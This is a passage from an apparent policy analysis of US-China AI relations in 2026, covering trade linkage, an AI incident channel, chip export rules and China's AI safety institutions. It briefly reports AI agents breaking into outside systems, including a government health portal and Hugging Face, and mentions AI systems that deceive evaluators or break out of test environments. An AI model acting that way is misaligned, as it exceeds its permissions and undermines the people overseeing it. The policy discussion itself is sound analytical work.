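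| Subject | Where the presidents agreed it | State after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Farm purchases | Beijing | Trump asked for more |
| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | In principle in Beijing, with a list in Washington | No starting date |
| Coal purchases | Washington | Deliveries due in 2027 and 2028 |
| AI dialogue | Beijing, with a name and a next date in Washington | Both sides promise more cooperation |
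| AI incident channel | Washington | No public definition of an incident |
| Human control of military AI | Shenzhen | No written text |

### Were the AI terms part of a bargain?

Before the 1978 Bonn summit, Schmidt told the Americans that he would expand the German economy as part of a package. The public record of the 2026 meetings contains no comparable offer. The published texts list AI next to trade, but they also list many other things, including a statement that no country should charge tolls on international waterways, so AI's place in the list does not show that it was part of a trade bargain.

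The timing also suggests that the AI terms did not depend on a trade deal. On 6 May, before Trump's trip, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an AI dialogue led by Bessent, according to Fudan University. In September, Bessent worked on the incident channel at talks with Chinese officials before the summit (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). American officials then announced plans for the channel before the presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). A negotiator who meant to exchange the channel for a trade concession would have done better to keep the plans private until he had the concession.

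The AI terms were also easy to accept. A dialogue and a telephone line need no vote in Congress and have cost AI companies nothing so far. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He accepted the dialogue on that condition, and no one had to offer him a benefit from China to win his support. China's foreign ministry publicly favoured working with Washington on AI.

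The best evidence probably comes from November. The tariff cuts had stalled and the United States had just tightened its limits on AI chips, but Xi still agreed to a new principle on military AI, according to Bessent. If Beijing had been giving ground on AI in return for trade and technology, it would have had good reason to stop.

Trade and the AI talks are still probably connected. Trade was the main reason the presidents kept meeting, and the meetings gave AI a place on the agenda. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thought that results on farm trade, a relatively easy subject, could build trust for harder ones like AI. Failed tariff talks may also encourage an AI dialogue, because leaders want something to announce after a summit and a dialogue is among the easiest things to announce. The two governments could have made a private bargain. The public learned what the leaders had said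 to each other in Bonn only years later, when governments released the records. But present evidence suggests that the two governments announced the AI terms alongside the trade terms without exchanging one for the other.

### Who gained

On paper, American farmers gained the most from the three meetings, followed by coal producers. Trump had reasons to care about both, since he had promised the coal industry hundreds of millions of dollars in June and Republicans lost heavily in the November midterm elections, including in farm states. In China, the tariff list would help makers of toys and household goods if the cuts ever take effect.

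None of these groups has much to do with AI. Cattle farmers don't train models, and a law on AI incidents would not burden a toy factory in Guangdong. There is no sign that any of them took a position on the AI dialogue, let alone changed one. In principle this does not matter, because synergistic linkage doesn't change opinions. But its effect would have to appear in votes or lobbying, for example if farm-state senators backed an AI agreement to protect their states' exports, and there was no AI agreement for them to vote on.

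The deals benefited people who had no reason to resist AI rules and gave little or nothing to the groups those rules would affect. Chinese AI companies, which would have to report their accidents and open their models to tests, lost access to American computing power in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. American AI companies also got nothing from the purchases, though they had not faced any new obligations.

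### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The September fact sheet does not define "AI incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers about what the channel would be used for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the trigger to be an AI agent that gets into websites or other systems without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought anything involving nuclear command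 should reach the two presidents quickly.

These definitions would give different results for the same event. During 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including an Australian government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would require a call to Beijing after a similar break-in at a Chinese portal even if the agent did no damage, while Chan's might not. A call may be most needed when there is no damage, because Chinese officials who found the agent first would have to guess whether the United States had sent it. Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

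The channel also depends on rules inside each country. Triolo said both governments would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Washington could not tell Beijing about an accident that a company had hidden from it. Technical staff, possibly within existing AI safety institutes, would have to judge the reports.

Every report would also reveal something to the other government. Telling Beijing that an unreleased American model escaped its test environment, for example, would show that the model exists and roughly what it can do. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

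In a speech in New York nine days before Shenzhen, Bessent said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). On the four-grade scale, the channel will count as a change in institutions once it has staff. Until then it is a change in language, like the "joint guardrails" and the principle on military AI.

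### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States already required licences to ship its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. On 15 November the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

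Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to a company headquartered in China or one of about twenty other countries. The units are of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, at some 16,000 units each. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work across them.

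The rule also applies to chips already installed. A foreign data centre needs permission to start renting more than the limit to a Chinese customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the bureau considers those countries likely smuggling routes. Companies based in the United States can avoid this requirement if they report their shipments.

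The bureau's announcement, BIS (2026), describes the text of the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets that phrase as a sign of a split within the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had favoured selling American chips to China, as had Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Bessent took a harder line.

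So the rule looks more like the outcome of an argument in Washington than a move in a negotiation with Beijing. Trump had told reporters that he would rather not insult China just before arriving there (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*), and there is no sign that he offered in Shenzhen to soften the rule. It could still be a bargaining chip, created just before the summit to be given away later, since officials will judge licence applications case by case and so have room to relax it.

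### Could chips buy safety commitments?

Chips would be a better thing than soybeans to offer in exchange for safety commitments. The Chinese companies that would have to accept safety tests and incident reports also want more computing power, so the companies taking on the obligations would benefit from the deal. They also have few other suppliers, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

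The US administration already levies a "chip tax" on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). Anyone willing to sell the chips for revenue can hardly object on principle to asking for safety tests as well.

The November rule makes such a trade somewhat easier to imagine. If China breaks its promise, the United States cannot get back chips that are already there, but a data centre can cut off a customer who rents computing. A licence could let a Chinese company rent more than the limit for six months at a time if it tests its models for dangerous abilities and reports accidents. No official appears to have proposed this.

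I think the best argument for keeping chip controls out of any bargain is that trading computing power for safety measures would give China a reason to hold back measures it now takes in its own interest until Washington made an offer. China agreed to the incident channel without getting any chips in return.

Another objection is that computing power adds to the danger the commitments are meant to reduce. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Amodei makes a similar case for the lead. On this view, a deal that helps China train stronger models in return for a promise to test them could leave everyone less safe, particularly since outsiders can count chips much more easily than they can check whether a company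 tested its models honestly.

China may not want American chips enough to agree on AI risk in return. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for H200s, which he put down to China building its own industry. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) believe that more American curbs will only speed this up. Trump has similarly said that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". But few orders for one chip do not prove that Chinese companies have all the computing power they want. If they did, there would have been no need for a rule to stop them renting it abroad. If American chips are losing value as a bargaining tool, that is a reason to use them soon rather than not at all.

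The deal would also have to pass in Washington, where adding chips could lose more votes than it gains. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 legislators supported an AI agreement and 51 votes were needed. Suppose a clause allowing chip sales wins over 12 members whose districts would profit, but 15 of the original 40 withdraw their support because they don't want China to have the chips. Support would fall from 40 votes to 37. This is a realistic danger because some people who worry about AI, including Amodei, also want to keep chips from China. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls, and some of them also want much tougher rules on AI at home.

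The case for offering China chips is therefore weak for measures like the incident channel, which both governments want anyway. It is stronger for commitments that would hurt, such as a limit on how fast companies may train new models. Salib doubts that China would accept any deal that kept it permanently second, and if the United States rules out any change to its chip controls, it has little else to offer the Chinese companies that would have to slow down. But neither government is close to such a deal, and Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be near the most the relationship can bear. He pointed out that China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

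### How a trade dispute can take an AI agreement hostage

Linking issues also lets each side threaten to withdraw cooperation on one issue to win concessions on another. If an AI agreement is part of a trade package, a government that is losing a tariff dispute can threaten to stop reporting AI accidents unless the other side gives way.

Many disputes could set this off at the end of 2026, and people who knew nothing about AI incidents would decide most of them. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the tariff truce was to end on 10 January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the latest curbs, and that members of Congress were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars. Another bill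 would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

China has cut off talks over an unrelated dispute before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled several military meetings and suspended talks on climate change. No deal had linked these to Taiwan. Formally linking issues in a deal would make such retaliation easier to justify, since the terms would allow it.

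An incident channel suffers more than most agreements from being tied to trade, because governments need it most when relations are at their worst. During a tariff war, Chinese officials who find an American AI agent in a power company's network are more likely to assume an attack. If the tariff war has also closed the channel, they have nobody to ask. The Americans and Chinese who wrote the nuclear hotline agreements of earlier decades had no reason to make them depend on grain sales, and the same reasoning applies to an AI incident channel.

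Linking AI terms to trade could still be useful, because it would give the injured side a way to punish cheating. If nothing else depends on the AI terms, a government that hides an accident loses little when the other finds out. Punishment matters more for burdensome limits, which a side can gain by breaking, than for a warning line, which each side has its own reasons to use. A sensible arrangement might therefore keep the warning line separate and link only the commitments that companies would be tempted to break.

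Both governments have kept AI separate from their disputes so far. Bessent said that the principle on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and Beijing protested against the chip rule but, as far as is known, did not threaten the AI talks. But the separation depends on a few people. Bessent leads on the AI dialogue, negotiates on trade and helped to write the chip rule, so a dispute over one could easily spread to the others. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thought Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the midterms. Negotiators have left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to the Miami summit, which gives them three or four weeks before the truce expires.

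## Did foreign scientists and institutions change Beijing's position?

The trade terms of 2026 do not explain why Xi Jinping's government was willing to discuss AI accidents at all. Chinese scientists in touch with colleagues abroad may have convinced officials that advanced AI is dangerous. Or officials may have cared little about the danger and wanted a say in rules that foreigners had begun to write. Fear of AI would give the government a reason to restrain its own companies, but if it only wanted influence over the rules, it could send a delegate and do nothing more.

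The best-documented case is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025 and whose leaders call it China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues based their history of it on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. The interviews may be biased, because people who help found an organisation tend to remember its origins favourably. Guest, one of Singer's two co-authors, had also written the guide to unofficial dialogues with China, so he had some reason to hope that such contacts work. But much of the study's evidence doesn't fit a simple success story, which makes its account more believable.

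### What Chinese scholars already believed

A few Chinese scientists were worrying about catastrophic AI risks by the late 2010s, before any of the joint statements with foreigners. In 2019 Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, led the drafting of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about artificial general intelligence that improves itself until it far surpasses people. He and his co-authors thought the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, notes that foreign researchers had long debated the same argument. The paper was unusual mainly because of Gao's standing. He advises the government and, as of 2024, was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo,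 the party's leadership body.

In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms for AI that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles released in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. In Shenzhen in November 2026 he told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This wording cannot have come from the scientists' dialogues, because the committee used it two years before they began at the end of October 2023.

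Foreign ideas may still have influenced the 2021 norms, since the people who wrote them read foreign research. According to Sheehan, much of the later Chinese work on keeping powerful models under control also builds on work from Western universities. Such influence is probably real, but it is nearly impossible to date or to separate from ordinary scientific exchange.

Regulators wrote China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022 mainly to keep politically sensitive material off the internet. In 2023 they softened a draft regulation on generative AI because the leadership wanted economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The final version called for equal attention to development and safety.

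### From signatures to an institute

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made AI risk a prominent subject in China, as it did elsewhere. In May 2023 several Chinese academics and business leaders, including Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The statement ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others signed the scientists' statement near Oxford that October.

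The British government then invited China to the Bletchley summit, which many people in Britain opposed. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had been an AI researcher. China signed the summit's declaration, which mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models but requires nothing of its signatories. At the summit, the British and American governments also announced their AI safety institutes. These announcements probably helped Chinese scholars worried about AI more than the declaration did, because they gave the scholars something specific to ask their own government for.

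At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, took part in a discussion of AI safety. Several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute. In July the Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted a decision calling for a system to oversee AI safety. The decision did not mention an institute, but some people took it as a sign that the leadership might accept one.

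Several groups then competed for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, as did websites that claimed to represent China's safety institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in a September speech at the United Nations he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The government made no announcement for the rest of the year. The association launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, with the same Chinese name as the network on Zeng's slide.

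Four people did most to prepare the ground, and they had different kinds of influence.

Andrew Yao made the warnings respectable. He won the Turing Award and spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004. Graduates of his selective programme at Tsinghua have founded leading AI companies, and in 2024 Xi wrote him a public letter of praise. That July, according to Singer and colleagues, Yao told an audience in Shanghai that researchers had suddenly learned how to make "a new species" far stronger than people, and that it would wipe out humanity if nobody acted. A party official could dismiss such a warning much more easily if it came from a foreign campaigner.

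Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, expressed the concerns in policy terms. He chaired the 2021 committee and led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. They presented it in Shanghai in July 2024. Two months later, Chinese and Western scientists, including Xue, used the same claim as the title of their Venice statement. The idea seems to have moved from China into an international text, though other people had probably thought of it too.

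Fu Ying publicly promoted the association, announcing it at the Paris summit and in an English-language newspaper article, where she wrote that it had been "established with government support". In the article she also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that publishing powerful models for anyone to download could be catastrophic. Fu argued that this openness makes problems easier to find. China's leading developers publish many of their models this way, so on this issue her contact with foreign scientists had not persuaded her to take a position against the interests of Chinese industry.

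Zeng Yi carried messages between the United Nations and Beijing. He served on the UN's advisory body on AI and the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report. In China, he sits on a national AI governance committee and directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models. His networks and institutes also show that he was one of the competitors in 2024, with an interest in a Chinese counterpart he might help run.

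The four worked mostly through universities. Sheehan says Chinese officials tend to consult academics on AI, while American officials listen to company executives. A scientist in Montreal who convinces a colleague at Tsinghua may therefore be more likely to reach a government than one who convinces a colleague at Stanford.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials use it for accidents, cyberattacks, threats to the state and politically sensitive content. A sentence about AI *anquan* may therefore be about a model that escapes its makers' control or a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen Square. Sheehan translates the word as "safety/security" when its meaning is unclear.

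The ambiguity affects even short news reports. In Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi wants to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which also credits Xinhua, he wants to prevent its "security risks". An English reader would associate the first phrase with accidents and the second with spies or hackers.

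The phrase about human control is clearer, but party leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and China's control over its own technology, rather than whether a machine obeys its operators. The party also has an old saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The saying uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so an official can argue that slowing down AI would itself be unsafe.

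The placement of the Third Plenum clause on AI suggests that China's leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind. The clause is in the national security section, in a part about public safety and emergency response, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The party's concerns about online content appear in a separate section.

Two commentaries that followed the plenum decision emphasized different concerns. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official from Jiangsu Province, writing in the *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable, which sounds much closer to foreign scientists' concerns. The translation also matters, because lawyers would expect more from the "supervision and regulation system" in Sheehan's more literal version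 than from the "oversight systems" in the party's English version.

The English translation of the association's launch document proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text proposes only early warning about such systems and does not mention thresholds. An inspector can ask whether a company has crossed a threshold, but a promise to give warning leaves open what would count as dangerous. The English version also translates the same Chinese phrase for safety technology as "safety technologies" in one paragraph and "security research" in another.

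The association's name also differs between the two languages, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The ambiguity of *anquan* may have helped them in the same way. A scholar can truthfully describe a project as AI safety to foreign colleagues and as AI *anquan* to a ministry, even if the colleagues and the ministry disagree about what the danger is.

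### Why the government backed the association

The association's form meets the tests of foreign influence. The British and American institutes predate it by more than a year, and identifiable people who had met those institutes' founders or advisers then built the Chinese counterpart. The launch document describes other countries setting up such bodies to speed up "evaluation, research, and standard setting", which are largely the functions the British institute had claimed in 2023. Beijing usually handles such matters through the United Nations, but the group also worked outside it because the safety institutes had their own network.

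As of mid-2025, the British institute that the founders copied had more than 100 full-time staff and the equivalent of about $68 million a year, while the Chinese association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. It used Tsinghua's telephone number and address, and its website was only in English. Some of its members do test models. The Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry test for risks ranging from harm to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. But they did this before they joined, and outsiders cannot always judge how good the tests are. Another member, an industrial research centre under the same ministry, has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to represent development interests.

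Singer and colleagues believe that the government's support came mainly from a wish to take part in global governance. Sheehan had made a similar observation about Bletchley, where signing ensured that China kept its place in the discussion. The organisation's English-only website and Paris launch fit this explanation, since one would expect both from a body meant for foreigners. Its creation also didn't require anyone in China to do anything differently.

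Even if China created the association out of a wish for status, foreign institutions still changed what it set up. If Britain and the United States had not created safety institutes, China would have had no group to join and no need for a body to represent it there. But the association is poor evidence of whether foreign scientists changed what China's leaders think about AI.

Statements for a domestic audience are better evidence. The Third Plenum decision instructs Chinese officials, so it was probably not written to impress foreigners. The same is true of the official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the association's experts may be influencing the leadership.

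Beijing's wording on AI risk has a simpler source than foreign advice, though foreign influence is possible. The Third Plenum had used almost the same terms for biosecurity, where it asked for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control". Chinese officials seem to be adding AI to an existing list of possible disasters and responding in their usual way. Progress at home may also have influenced the leadership. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shook financial markets abroad, and its head met Xi soon afterwards. Once Chinese companies could build models of that quality, an accident might begin in China, which gave the leadership a reason to think about emergencies without any foreign advice.

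The June 2024 panel with Tegmark is weak evidence of foreign influence. The party spends months drafting a plenum decision, so a conference conversation in June is very unlikely to have produced a clause in July. The panel may still have helped by letting Chinese scholars publicly praise the idea of an institute in reply to a foreign guest, which is safer than proposing it themselves.

By the tests used here, foreign institutions had a demonstrated influence on the creation of the association, and foreign scientists had a plausible influence on the leadership's concern about AI accidents. The second claim would be much stronger if a drafting paper from before July 2024 cited Yao, Xue or one of the joint statements.

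### Company promises, standards and laws

Foreign influence is easiest to see in the promises of Chinese companies. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers pledged to publish safety frameworks that set the risk thresholds at which they would take protective measures. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. MiniMax and 01.AI joined during the Paris summit. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry also wrote a Chinese version, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

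Some companies that had not signed the international promises signed the Chinese version. They may have found it easier to make promises to their own ministry than to a summit of foreign governments. It is hard to tell how much either set of promises has changed what companies do, since both are voluntary and Chinese companies had published little safety research by 2024 compared with universities.

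China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has since published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which names the dangers that worry foreign scientists most. According to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express interview with the analyst Poe Zhao, it covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also asks developers to check safety during training.

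This list closely resembles the red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, which included self-improvement and deception. The scientists may plausibly have influenced the framework, but the committee could also have drawn on examples American companies had published of models that deceived people or got round their controls. The framework is only guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

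Chinese law on AI developers still mostly concerns the content their models produce. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers a service to the public in mainland China may have to file it with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms. Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that China also requires labels on AI-generated content and limits how humanlike chatbots can behave.

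The duties apply only to services offered to the public, so a model that a company uses only in its own research may escape them. This gap is serious for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also running inside a company's tests. Zhao notes that Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing place inside laboratories. American law does not either, though Amodei has proposed this for American companies.

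China already makes developers register most new public models and submit them to tests before release. The government could add tests for biological or cyber dangers to this procedure, which companies already know. Sheehan suggested in 2024 that evaluations by state-affiliated laboratories might one day become part of the regulations. Such a step would be the strongest sign so far that foreign warnings had changed Chinese policy, unless it followed an accident in China.

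The table below applies the four grades to the changes described here.

| Change | Grade | Evidence of foreign influence |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's phrase about human control, 2023 to 2026 | Language | Other causes fit better, since a Chinese committee used it in 2021 |
| Third Plenum clause and Politburo warning, 2024 and 2025 | Language | Plausible |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Institutions | Shown for its form |
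| Safety promises by seventeen companies | Language, on the companies' part | Plausible, with a clear foreign model |
| Third version of the governance framework | Language | Plausible |
| Agreement to an AI incident channel, September 2026 | Negotiating position | Plausible, since Washington proposed it, but Beijing had its own reasons |
| Tests and registration for public AI services | Binding rules | Other causes fit better, chiefly control of content |

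No binding rule in the table deals mainly with loss of control. Xi's speeches suggest why such a rule has not been urgent. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, on the day he spoke to Trump about AI risks, Xi described the digital economy and AI as "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and called for "the broad application of AI" (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC*). A day earlier, he had presented China to business leaders as a huge testing ground for robots and driverless cars (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*).

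### What Chinese and American officials fear

Chan argues that Western experts too often assume that Beijing shares their fears. In his account, Chinese political leaders and company founders don't warn, as Sam Altman did in 2015, that superhuman AI could end humanity. They also think AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself, partly because Chinese companies are short of computing power. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, children's safety, dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the party.

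This seems to contradict Singer and colleagues, who found growing official talk of catastrophic risks. Much of the difference comes from who is speaking. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, Yao called for a quick shift of research towards safety, while Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Both have influence with the government, and a foreigner who meets Yao at a dialogue may misjudge what officials in Beijing believe. Catastrophic risk is also broader than extinction risk, and a government can plan for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid without thinking that machines will take over.

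Chan finds some signs that Beijing is taking large-scale dangers more seriously, above all in cybersecurity. In 2026 many Chinese people installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, and officials quickly warned that it could expose their data. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with greatly improved hacking abilities, and the Chinese soon grasped its implications for national security. In both cases a foreign product or announcement changed the Chinese debate, rather than a scientist's argument. This kind of influence is likely to lead China to build defences against foreign AI, but it gives China no particular reason to slow down its own.

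### The reaction to American calls for a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called in an essay for a slower pace and for keeping advanced chips from China, a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about the essay. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The *Global Times* had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

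The minister of state security had published his own essay the day before. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. He sees American dominance in AI as one of the dangers, so he would not consider a proposal that would preserve it a safety measure.

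Two days after Guo's answer, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported in the *Global Times* that Chinese experts saw no real difference between Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to, because in their view both sides want to contain China. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had just said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead, and Amodei wanted the country to slow down only as far as that lead allowed. The experts had a point, since both men wanted to keep the lead, but the two positions would lead to very different amounts of AI development in the United States.

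None of these critics denied that AI is dangerous. Another *Global Times* article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), reported the view that the winner of an AI race would face the same risks as the loser, and that the major powers should cooperate. Amodei had presented his warning together with the measures, so Chinese officials could accept the warning and reject the measures.

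This looks like the backlash that Putnam called negative reverberation. Confirming that would require evidence that someone in China who favoured a slowdown lost influence because of the essay, and none has emerged. Chinese companies were already trying to catch up, as Chan notes, and would probably have rejected a slowdown however politely an American had asked for one. Some of the anger also had another cause. A few days before the essay appeared, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models. Beijing's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of wanting a monopoly.

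The articles by Qi and Chen are also in English, and the *Global Times* writes its English edition largely for foreigners. The articles show what the party wants foreigners to think of its position, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese readers heard. The practical damage was also small. Less than two weeks after Guo's remarks, Xi agreed in Washington to the incident channel and a date for the next AI talks.

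Soon after that summit, a more open proposal came from Liu Chong, who directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an institute linked to the same security ministry. Liu wants China and the United States to begin by agreeing on a common language for AI risks, the Korean correspondent 최 writes in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, relaying a report in the *South China Morning Post*. Under his proposal, the two countries would not have to share technology or adopt the same industrial policy, and the arrangement should survive even if their competition gets worse.

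Liu thinks this language should answer questions such as how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous and which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident. He also wants shared criteria for when growing danger means that developers should slow or stop training a model. The American employees asked for something similar in July, though Liu didn't suggest that anyone should slow down yet.

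Liu disagrees with the scientists of the international dialogues, who have asked for fixed red lines since 2024, with Yao and Fu among the signatories. He thinks the technology changes too fast for clear limits and prefers a system that adjusts its response as the danger grows. Such a system may suit a fast-moving technology, but a government can also adjust it whenever a limit becomes inconvenient. Liu also wants stricter supervision of the leading companies and thinks American ones should be first to disclose more, because many of their best models are closed to outsiders.

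The Chinese side already knew the idea of shared terms, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had published their glossary two years earlier. Liu could have taken the idea from them, or seen the need for it himself because the presidents had just agreed to report incidents without defining the term. His institute is linked to the ministry, so he was probably not speaking against official wishes, but that link does not make his list the government's position. Seven weeks later in Shenzhen, Xi spoke to Trump about communication and human control but not about when training should stop.

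## Has influence from abroad moved Washington?

On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would set up an AI Safety Institute. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a British one six days earlier. This is the most promising case that foreigners can move the American government on AI risk, because a new public body followed directly from an international meeting.

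### The institute announced at Bletchley

Much of the institute's work was already planned. On 30 October, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI models. These included guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Even earlier, Congress had asked NIST for voluntary guidance on AI risk, which it published in January 2023. Raimondo placed the new institute inside NIST, where its staff took on these tasks.

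The institute's name and timing probably came from the summit. Biden's order did not mention an AI Safety Institute, and ministers like to have something to announce at a summit. But six days was too short for the Americans to copy a British plan from scratch. Sunak had announced the summit during a visit to Washington in June, so officials had months to compare ideas, and either side could have borrowed from the other. By the tests used here, foreign influence on the institute's name and timing is plausible, but domestic plans better explain its work.

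Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The staff kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers under voluntary agreements with companies, but Lutnick also asked them to assess Chinese models and to guard American companies against burdensome rules from foreign governments. Raimondo had presented the institute to foreign ministers 19 months earlier as a contribution to shared safety.

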